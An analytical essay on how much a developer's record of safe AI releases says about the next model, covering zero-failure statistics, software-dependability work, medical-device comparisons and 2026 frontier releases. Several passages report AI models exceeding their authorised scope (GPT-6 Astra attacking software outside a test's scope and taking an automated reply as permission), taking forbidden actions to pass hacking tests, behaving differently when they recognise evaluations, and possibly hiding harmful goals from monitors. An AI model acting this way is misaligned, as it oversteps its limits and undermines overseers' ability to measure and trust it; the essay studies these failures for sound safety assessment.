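Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that dividing three by the number of cases without a complication gives an approximate upper limit on its risk, with 95% confidence. This shortcut works well for more than about 30 cases. After 300 operations without a particular complication, a surgeon can rule out only a risk above about 1%. By the exact formula, a developer would need 299 releases without disaster to rule out a risk above 1% with the same confidence, which would take about 30 years at ten releases a year.

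The other classic method is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. It starts by treating every possible risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then gives more weight to the risks that would make the observed record likely, and takes the average. The result is the same as adding one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary success to the record and counting the share of catastrophes. After 20 releases without a catastrophe, the estimated risk for the next one is therefore 1/22, or about 4.5%.

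| Clean releases | 95% upper bound | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The numbers differ because the bound is near the top of the range of risks that are plausible given the record, while Laplace's figure is an average over that range. The two are compatible. Someone who starts from Laplace's assumption and sees 20 clean releases should think the risk averages 4.5% and has a 5% chance of being above 13.3%. The average is the right figure for a bet on the next release, but the bound is more useful to a regulator who has to be confident that the risk is under a limit.

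Using the bound as if it were the average overstates the risk. A regulator who added up the bounds for ten developers with 20 clean releases each would expect 1.4 catastrophes from their next ten releases, one per developer, when the averages add up to 0.45. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can cause this kind of error when people use them in further calculations, and recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative".

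The same paper points out that different ways of representing ignorance give conflicting answers. Laplace's starting point implies a 50% chance that a developer's first release will be a catastrophe, which hardly anybody believes. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on risks near 0% and 100%, and gives an estimate of 2.4% after the same 20 releases. A candid reviewer would start from what the developer's tests and safeguards suggest, and might reach a much lower number, but most of the confidence would then come from these and little from the record.

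### When the next release is not like the others

Both methods assume that releases are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. An observer judging in advance would give the 21st release the same chance of disaster as the third.

AI models fit this assumption poorly. Lee and colleagues observe that engineers traditionally build a system to a specification, whereas developers discover much of what an AI model can do after training it. If only the last four of the 20 models could have helped anyone cause a catastrophe, only those four count as trials. The upper bound then rises from 14% to 53%, and Laplace's estimate from 4.5% to 17%. Several releases built on one underlying model also share its flaws, so five of them may provide little more evidence than one.

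A simple calculation shows what happens if the next model might be of a new kind. Let the chance of that be 20%, and let a model of a new kind have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it is of the old kind, Laplace's 1/22 still applies. The overall risk is then

0.8 × 1/22 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 13.6%

which is three times the original estimate. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured either of them. (That the result is close to the 13.9% bound is a coincidence.)

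A longer record would barely lower the estimate. It would still be 10.4% after 200 releases without disaster, and it could never fall below 10%, because the record contains no information about models of a new kind. The chance that should replace the 20% depends on how similar successive models are.

Lorenzo Strigini, who studies the reliability of critical software at City, University of London, uses the same arithmetic for ordinary safety claims. In a talk, he imagined an argument for a one-in-ten-million chance of a mishap per mission (Strigini, 2025). If the argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the chance of a mishap would then be one in a hundred, the overall chance is about one in a thousand. That is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

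He suggests adding a "backup claim", a weaker claim that would hold even if the main one failed. If the engineers could show that the risk would still be at most one in 10,000 if the main claim failed, the overall figure would fall to about one in 100,000. An AI developer could do something similar by limiting who can use a new model at first. In the calculation above, if this cut the risk posed by a new kind of model from 50% to 10%, the total would fall from 13.6% to 5.6%, a far bigger reduction than 180 more releases without disaster would bring.

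### What safety engineers conclude from past operation

Aviation regulators require that a catastrophic failure in a critical aircraft system be rarer than one in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) why nobody can demonstrate this just by running the software. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for some period without failure should give it even odds of running that long again without failure. To give it even odds of running for a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Similarly, Laplace's rule gives a developer with 20 catastrophe-free releases about a 51% chance of making 20 more without a catastrophe.

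Littlewood and Strigini also considered the argument that a company's methods have always worked, so its next product is probably sound. They applied Laplace's rule to it and called the results "rather disappointing". They thought even these results were probably optimistic, because the new product might not be similar enough to the old ones, and engineers had no convincing measure of software similarity to check this. Someone who already had great confidence in the methods could be very confident in the product, but one more success would add almost nothing to that confidence.

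Littlewood and Strigini used "success" to mean that a product met its reliability target, which requires more than avoiding a visible disaster. If each of 20 models had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, all 20 would miss a target of one in a thousand, but the developer would still have an 82% chance of seeing no catastrophe.

In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid. They explained that the limit on what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, and that some readers had wrongly supposed they set a fixed one. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests practical, but the main doubt then becomes whether the tests can be trusted.

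Later work suggests that a safe record can support smaller claims. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, a company would need about 275 million miles without a fatality. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose that the company instead estimate the chance of a mishap over a limited further period. If none occurs, the company can justify a longer period.

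Their method starts with the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Suppose the engineers put this at 90% before the first journey. After any stretch of driving without a mishap, they can be about 94% confident that the next stretch will have none either, even if it is five times as long. This holds on the most pessimistic assumptions about how often a faulty system would fail.

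But most of the confidence still comes from before the first journey. To be 95% sure of avoiding a mishap over as much driving again as the cars have already done, the engineers need to start with 82% confidence. For a hundred times as much driving, they need to start with almost 95%. A growing fleet also covers a given distance sooner. If a company adds cars at a steady rate, the next stretch of driving can be five times as long as everything so far but take only about 1.45 times as much time. An AI company with a growing number of customers would likewise reach a given amount of use sooner.

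The method works only under certain conditions:

- The engineers have good reason, before operation starts, to think that the system is probably free of dangerous faults, or has an extremely low rate of failure.
- Neither the system nor the way people use it changes, unless the engineers can show that the change does not make it less safe.
- Past use is a fair sample of future use. A summer of driving is a poor guide to winter.
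- There has been no mishap. In this version of the method, a single one destroys the confidence.

Bishop and colleagues think that these conditions could hold for an automated truck in a mine. They expect the method to apply to cars on public roads only for short periods between upgrades, since manufacturers update those cars often. Frontier models are more like the cars, because developers replace them within months and attackers keep changing how they use the models.

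Some engineers would give a system's past record more weight after a change. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, concede that this may be too strict, because small changes rarely make a system radically less reliable. They work out how much confidence a past record justifies when there is separate evidence that the change was an improvement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes further work of this kind, in which experience from before a change supports stronger claims when there is little experience since.

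One change that Salako and colleagues discuss is adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. The new system should fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too, so it is very probably no worse. An AI developer could make nearly the same argument after adding a misuse classifier to an unchanged model, but not after retraining the model, because retraining can create failures that the old model never had.

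### What the record leaves out

A developer's release record includes only the models that its reviewers judged safe. OpenAI's record doesn't include GPT-6.1 Astra, for example. The record is evidence about models that have passed a review, so a developer can't fairly use it to argue for a lighter review. If the developer with 20 clean releases had also held back five models, each with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing those five would have caused two catastrophes on average.

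Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody puts a vehicle on the road, even for a small trial, without some confidence that it is safe. But *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples where safety assessments made before operation turned out to be badly wrong.

Some harms also take time to appear, and others are never discovered. Researchers who study drug side effects have the same difficulty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reported no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Drug companies also receive reports from doctors and patients after a medicine goes on sale, but regulators tell them not to use the rate of these reports to estimate how common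 a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Both problems weaken the bound. If six of the 20 models are too recent for harm to have shown, only 14 count, and the bound rises from 14% to 19%. If there is also only a 50% chance that anyone would trace a catastrophe back to the model that contributed to it, the bound doubles to about 39%. The chance of tracing harm is probably lowest for models with open weights, since the developer can't see what people do with their copies.

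A record also depends on what the developer counts as a failure. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. That is far from a catastrophe as defined here, so a record of 20 releases that included it would still show no failures. If the developer claimed that its models had caused no *serious harm*, it would have to count at least one failure. With one failure in 20, Laplace's estimate doubles to 9% and the upper bound rises to 22%.

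The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify, because it involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its public guardrails. OpenAI could reasonably leave it out of a record of public releases, but someone assessing how dangerous the company's models are would want to include it.

### Many small observations

Defenders of the record can object that this arithmetic leaves out most of the evidence. It counts each release as a single pass or fail, even though people may hold millions of conversations with a model and give it long tasks that the developer monitors. For self-driving cars, Bishop and colleagues count trips or miles. They also distinguish accidents from "leading indicators", such as near misses and moments when a human driver has to take over, which can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

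Counting tasks instead of releases makes a large difference. Suppose a company checks 300,000 tasks that a model has done as an agent and finds no attempt to disable its monitoring. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that the model makes such attempts in fewer than one task in 100,000. Supporting a figure that low by counting releases would take about 300,000 releases, far more than is plausible.

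The company can also make the same measurements on the new model during a limited release, so it doesn't have to assume that the new model resembles the old one. If the old model had 10 near misses per million tasks and the new one has 40, the first 300,000 tasks should produce about 12 near misses instead of three. The company would probably notice the change before it released the model to everyone. This is the best statistical case for iterative deployment, since it relies on what the developer measures at each step.

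The objection succeeds for behaviour that is fairly common and easy to recognise, but it is less convincing for catastrophes. If customers give the model 100 million tasks a month, a rate of one in 100,000 still means 1,000 attempts. To turn those attempts into a risk of catastrophe, the company would need to know how many near misses occur for each disaster. Road-safety researchers can compare near misses with crashes, but AI developers have no catastrophes to compare theirs with.

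Testing and use also tend to reveal the common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command system whose engineers fixed faults as they found them. Increasing the testing nearly 12-fold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer that fixes every problem its users report could therefore see incidents fall sharply while the rarest and possibly worst faults remain.

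The fixes may not work. Bishop and colleagues cite a result that the total number of accidents over a system's life has a limit if each accident or near miss gives engineers some chance of removing the fault that caused it. They caution that with machine learning, repairs might just move the failure rate up and down.

Finally, most of the observations may be irrelevant to the danger. A hundred million conversations about recipes and spreadsheets are almost no evidence about whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon. The relevant trials are serious attempts by people with the skill and intention to make one. If 20 such attempts have all failed, the upper bound on the next one's chance of success is 14%, the same as the bound on the chance of disaster after 20 clean releases.

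## How alike successive models are

A developer that applies an earlier safety judgment to a new model, or cites its record with earlier models, assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. Outsiders can partly check this assumption because evaluators often run the same test on successive models. The results range from almost no difference to a new model succeeding every time at a task its predecessor always failed.

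### Sudden changes

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview about two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran both on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview an average of 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

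Mythos Preview finished the simulation in three of ten attempts and Opus 4.6 in none, which is weaker evidence of a difference in capability than it sounds. If the two were equally capable and three of the 20 attempts succeeded, all three would be Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time by chance. But AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. By the same calculation, chance would produce that large a gap over Opus 4.6 only about 0.5% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier one had never done. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new release.

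The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways, because it has no active defenders, gives the models network access from the start, and doesn't penalize them for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. These limits matter less for comparing the two models, since both attacked the same network.

Behaviour can change as sharply as ability. In September 2026 AISI reported on whether OpenAI's models would attack software outside the scope of a simulated security test. It looked for supply chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only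 certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others.

No real systems were at risk, and AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block this activity. In AISI's view, the main limitation was that a model might notice signs of a simulation and behave differently. It still thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. So the 29.2% doesn't mean that Astra was just a more reckless version of Sol. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but it isn't possible to tell how many from AISI's figures.

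The test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in gave the opposite result. Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while Sol did so at a rate of 48% according to OpenAI's launch announcement, or 56% according to its safety overview, on what appears to be the same test. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic workplace settings. Socket, a software security company, complained in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the announcement left out the less flattering outside findings, which were in the system card.

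Both results can be right, because a developer that knows about a failure can train the next model not to repeat it, but that model may still fail in a related situation that nobody has thought to train for. AISI found past incidents valuable for designing tests but called the search for new kinds of failure an urgent and open problem.

Neighbouring models differed most on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with modern defences and no planted route in. Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

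Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no people or AI systems were responding to the attack, and that a setup error gave the models more access than intended. Sol probably had the same extra access, and if so, the error doesn't explain why Sol failed and Astra didn't.

### Steady growth

Overall scores have changed more smoothly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests on one scale. The best score was about 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch estimates growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Growth between GPT-5 and Astra was about 16 points a year, which is close to that trend.

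Mythos Preview may also have been closer to the trend than it appeared in the attack simulation. AISI calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 excluding Mythos Preview, and every four months including it. An extreme outlier would probably have changed the doubling time more.

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above the trend of its earlier models. But Anthropic had been behind OpenAI on Epoch's index, and Mowshowitz suggests in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the steeper line for Anthropic's models may partly reflect the company catching up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview was therefore not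 an outlier, since two companies had reached a similar level at around the same time.

The case for continuity between models is weakest in hacking. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. Progress may also be speeding up more generally. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, a METR study published in November 2026 found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

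Even a perfectly steady trend would give little support to carry-over. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a model released a year after another can complete tasks eight times as long. Steady growth makes capabilities easier to forecast, but a reviewer can reuse an old judgment only if they have hardly grown. Anthropic may only have been catching up with a rival, but its reviewers still had to deal with the whole difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the model they had already assessed.

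### Why an average is easier to predict than a danger

An overall score can change smoothly while one ability jumps, partly because ups and downs cancel out in an average. Suppose an index averages 25 abilities that vary independently. From one model to the next, each ability rises by ten points on average, with a standard deviation of ten points. The index also rises by ten points on average, but with a standard deviation of only two. A forecast that the index will rise by between six and 14 points will be right about 95% of the time. An equally reliable forecast for a single ability would have to range from a fall of ten points to a rise of 30.

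Real models' abilities tend to rise together, so the index is less steady than in this example, and a reviewer can infer more from it about each ability. But a reviewer concerned about biological weapons still needs to measure a model's ability in biology.

Long tasks cause a different kind of surprise. If an attack has 32 steps and a model has to get every one right, its chance of finishing is its reliability on each step raised to the power 32:

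| Reliability on each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

A rise of nine percentage points in reliability turns a rare success into a likely one. The results on The Last Ones are a little like this. The average number of steps completed rose by about 40%, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten attempts. But some steps are much harder than others, and a model may be stuck at one until it acquires a particular skill.

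A new model can improve modestly on some tests and much more on others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five to nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on several professional and scientific tests. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. One of the tests behind that finding measures how much a model can cut the time needed to train a small language model, and Mowshowitz called the improvement on it "a huge jump".

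Evaluators also disagreed about how much had changed. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's tests at the High level in biology showed a slight decline, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. In hacking, AISI placed the new model at the frontier, but the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Whether the two models count as similar therefore depends on which danger is being tested, and sometimes on who runs the test.

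### Better aligned and more dangerous

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but still thought it riskier than earlier ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separately assesses how likely the model is to attempt something seriously harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Better alignment reduces only the number of attempts per task, so a better-aligned model can still be riskier if it performs more tasks or its attempts are more likely to succeed.

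The other parts of the risk had got worse. Mythos Preview was very good at software engineering and hacking, which also made it better at working around restrictions. Anthropic's staff used it heavily, and more autonomously than any earlier model. If a new model attempts harm half as often per task, but staff give it four times as many tasks and each attempt is 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the risk triples (0.5 × 4 × 1.5 = 3). Better monitoring can make attempts less likely to succeed, and Anthropic says its monitoring had improved since Opus 4.6.

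The document also contains an unusually explicit argument based on earlier models. Anthropic believed these models were too poor at deception to hide a consistent harmful goal through extensive use. If any had had such a goal, people would probably have seen warning signs, and nobody did. Anthropic inferred that its training methods tend to produce models without such goals, at least when the models are broadly similar to those it had already released.

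Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before, because the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gap between previous releases. It still counted the argument as some evidence, because it thought the parts of development that matter most for alignment had stayed similar enough. This seems a sensible way to use evidence from an earlier model, since Anthropic considered which parts still applied and reduced its confidence accordingly.

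The argument gets weaker as models get better at hiding things. Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal. If such a goal would produce visible warning signs 95% of the time, a period of use without any should lower their estimate to about 0.3%. If the model hides the goal well enough that signs would appear only 40% of the time, an equally long period without any should lower the estimate only to about 3%, which is roughly ten times as high.

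Anthropic's experiments have the same limitation. Using Claude Sonnet 4 models, its researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models and found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's much greater ability significantly limited its confidence that this result would still hold.

Anthropic warned that its present methods could prove inadequate for significantly more advanced systems, partly because it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It didn't think these errors posed a significant safety risk at that model's level of ability, but it said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. If Anthropic is right, the same process can be careful enough for one model but not for a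 more capable successor.

### How small steps add up

Most new models are closer to their predecessors than Mythos Preview was to Opus 4.6, and a reviewer might reasonably accept each small difference. But if reviewers compare each model only with the one before and allow it to be up to 10% riskier, the seventh successor could be almost twice as risky as the original, because 1.1⁷ is about 1.95. With a new model every sixty days, the interval between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, that would take 14 months.

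The risk does not necessarily rise this way, because some models will be safer than the last and a developer may improve its safeguards between releases. But developers under pressure to release are likely to use whatever margin the rule allows, and the risk can then build up without any reviewer approving a model that looked alarming.

A fixed reference model prevents this. If reviewers compare every new model with the original, the seventh successor, like the first, can be at most 10% riskier than the original. When a model fails that comparison, the developer can assess it in full and make it the new reference. The European rule on similar models appears to work this way.

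A fixed reference also makes drift easier to detect. Suppose the original model misbehaves in 10% of test runs and its successor in 11%. Evaluators would need about 15,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few expensive tests are that large, so the increase would probably look like noise at every step. If the rate kept rising by a tenth with each model, it would reach 19.5% by the seventh successor, and about 215 runs of each model would be enough to distinguish that successor from the original.

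#### The 510(k) route for medical devices

American regulation of medical devices already allows safety to be judged through a chain of comparisons. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can bring many kinds of device to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The company usually doesn't have to run a clinical trial. The predicate may itself have been compared with an older predicate, and the chain can go back to devices sold before the system began in 1976, which never had to pass this kind of review.

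In 2010 DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants, in which metal moved against metal, because too many patients needed a second operation. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced the American version's predicates, the earlier devices used for comparison, back through more than five decades and 95 devices. These included metal-on-metal hips that manufacturers had stopped selling after high rates of failure. Each comparison could look reasonable even though the chain had started from devices that surgeons would no longer want to use.

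A US Institute of Medicine committee concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) route was not designed to establish whether devices are safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. In its defence, the route gets modest improvements to patients without years of trials, and the riskiest devices are supposed to take a stricter route. People make much the same case for applying safety judgments about an earlier AI model to a minor update.

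The FDA uses a fixed reference in one situation, when a manufacturer changes its own device. Under FDA guidance, the manufacturer should compare the changed device with the last version the agency cleared, counting all the changes since then together. But in 2018 the FDA said that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on comparisons with devices more than ten years old, and worried that these did not reflect modern standards of safety. An AI developer that kept the same reference for years would have a similar problem, because a new model can match the old one on every test and still be unsafe once attackers have learned new methods.

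### When the tests stop distinguishing models

A fixed reference helps only if tests can still distinguish between the models. In AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks, only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It did so even though AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in these tests to keep results comparable over the years. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task must be before they start to fail.

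The limit allows the comparison to continue, but it understates what all the models can do. AISI found that newer models gain disproportionately from a higher limit, so a tight one may make the new model look more like the old one than it would if a well-funded attacker were using it. In a summary of later work, AISI confirms that raising the limit changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

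GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed every uninterrupted run of Zero Energy, so their success rates don't distinguish them, but their times and costs do. According to Help Net Security, a typical run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Measuring time and cost is a good way to learn more from a saturated test, since more criminals can afford a cheaper attack. These measurements can't show which harder networks one model could break into and the other couldn't.

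Evaluators can write harder tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra scored well above GPT-5.6 Sol on it. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra did better than Sol on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, but most of the Medium and Hard ones remained unsolved and neither model solved an Elite one. The unsolved challenges leave room to measure the next model. When evaluators write a new test, they also have to run it on older models, because there are no earlier scores to compare with.

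Cheating also distorts comparisons. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes took forbidden or out-of-scope actions to succeed at its hacking tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Evaluators who count those successes may overestimate a model's skill at the intended task, but excluding them may mean ignoring an ability that a real attacker could use.

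The hardest problem arises when models recognise tests. Suppose two models each misbehave in 20% of the situations they think are real and 2% of those they recognise as tests. If the older model recognises 30% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in 14.6% of runs. If the newer one recognises 80%, they will see it misbehave in 5.6%. The newer model would appear to misbehave less than half as often, although it would behave the same in real use.

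This possibility isn't remote, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI also can't easily correct for it. OpenAI revised Astra's system card to clarify that it measured such awareness only where the model expressed it in its written reasoning, so a model that recognised a test without writing this down would not be counted. Astra was already better than Sol at controlling what it wrote.

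Mowshowitz suspects, but doesn't claim to have proved, that the biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra were contradictory because the model did worse on some tests when it detected that they were tests. A slight fall in a dangerous ability would normally help a developer carry over the previous model's assessment, but here reviewers would first have to find out whether the model had become less capable or had only scored below its ability.

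## What developers decided when the next model came

Reviewers have to decide whether to release a new model even when they can't establish how similar it is to an earlier one. Outsiders seldom see all the evidence the reviewers weigh, but they can usually see the company's decision. They can therefore use the decisions of 2026 to test whether one release "implies" the next in the predictive sense, meaning that the developer will release the next model.

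Developers released some models and withheld others. Anthropic withheld one model, put another of the same class on general release nine weeks later, and had paused its releases by the end of November. OpenAI released a model that had reached the highest cybersecurity rating in its framework, shelved its successor within a month, and then released the next one.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In February 2026 Anthropic's most capable model on general release was Claude Opus 4.6. The company was already training Claude Mythos Preview, and saw early signs that it would be much more capable. Anthropic therefore held, for the first time, a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. The review went well, and staff started using the model.

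In April, Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, largely because the model was so good at hacking. The company let its own staff use the model and offered it to chosen organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The terms restricted these organisations to cybersecurity work.

The release of Opus 4.6 did not indicate that Anthropic would restrict a later model. Neither did its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic said did not require the restriction. Anthropic believed that the risk of someone using the later model to develop a new biological or chemical weapon would remain low even after a general release. A forecaster who knew the policy well could easily have wrongly predicted a general release.

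Anthropic planned to learn from Mythos Preview while it developed new models for the public and safeguards for them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had said broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. Progress on safeguards would therefore have been a better guide to the next decision than the number of past releases.

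On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of one new model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, including those who already had Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Fable 5 came with conservative guardrails, which Mythos 5 dropped in areas such as cybersecurity.

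Fable 5's main safeguard passes customers' requests for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which Axios describes as not capable enough to complete the dangerous ones. Anthropic was therefore still relying on an earlier model, but unusually, it didn't have to argue that Fable 5 resembled that model, because Opus 4.8 would be answering customers on the most dangerous subjects.

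This works only when the system recognises a dangerous request. If it caught 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, Opus 4.8 would receive those 99 and the much more capable model would receive the other one. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research and labs, said the company had tested the safeguards internally and with outside attackers. She called the initial settings "deliberately more conservative", so some legitimate scientists and security staff would also get answers from the weaker model.

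Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general release. Fable 5 was a later model of the same class with safeguards that Mythos Preview had lacked, so the company could release it without admitting that its decision in April had been a mistake. A photo caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) blurs this difference by describing "the model" as one that Anthropic initially deemed too dangerous to release.

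Still, nine weeks is a short time to go from having no adequate safeguards to releasing a product for everyone. Anthropic may simply have built the missing safeguards in that time. It did add the redirection, and it continued to keep the less restricted version from the public. Commercial pressure may also have shortened the wait, since Fable 5 cost customers twice as much as the company's Opus models and each week of delay presumably meant lost revenue. Both explanations could be true, because commercial pressure gives a company more reason to build safeguards quickly and to judge them adequate.

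Price complicates the April decision too. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*. So few ordinary customers might have paid for Mythos Preview even if Anthropic had offered it to them, and withholding it may have been a smaller sacrifice than it looked. (Anthropic later took down access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time, but that was a separate decision from the launch.)

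### Fewer blocks, then a pause

Anthropic kept releasing models through the summer and autumn, including Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. On 9 November it announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again two versions of one model. They produced text up to 30% faster than the 5.1 versions and cost 20% less, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026). In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more software flaws than Mythos 5.1.

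More people could now use the less restricted version. In April, a little over 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. By November, organisations working in cybersecurity or the life sciences could apply for access through one of two verification programmes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that business customers outside the cybersecurity programme could also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Anthropic had eased its original restriction on this class of model in steps.

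The public version also became less restrictive. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic considered the safeguards as robust as before, which is possible if most of the blocked requests had been harmless. If the old filter blocked 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, a better filter might block only 450 and still catch all 20, while a worse one might also block 450 but let ten of the dangerous ones through. Customers couldn't distinguish these two cases by the number of blocks alone, so they had to rely on Anthropic's tests.

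The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model before its release, and Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Anthropic acknowledged that this evidence was weaker because the two versions' outputs more often expressed suspicion of a test than those of any other recent Claude model, which made behaviour in real use harder to predict.

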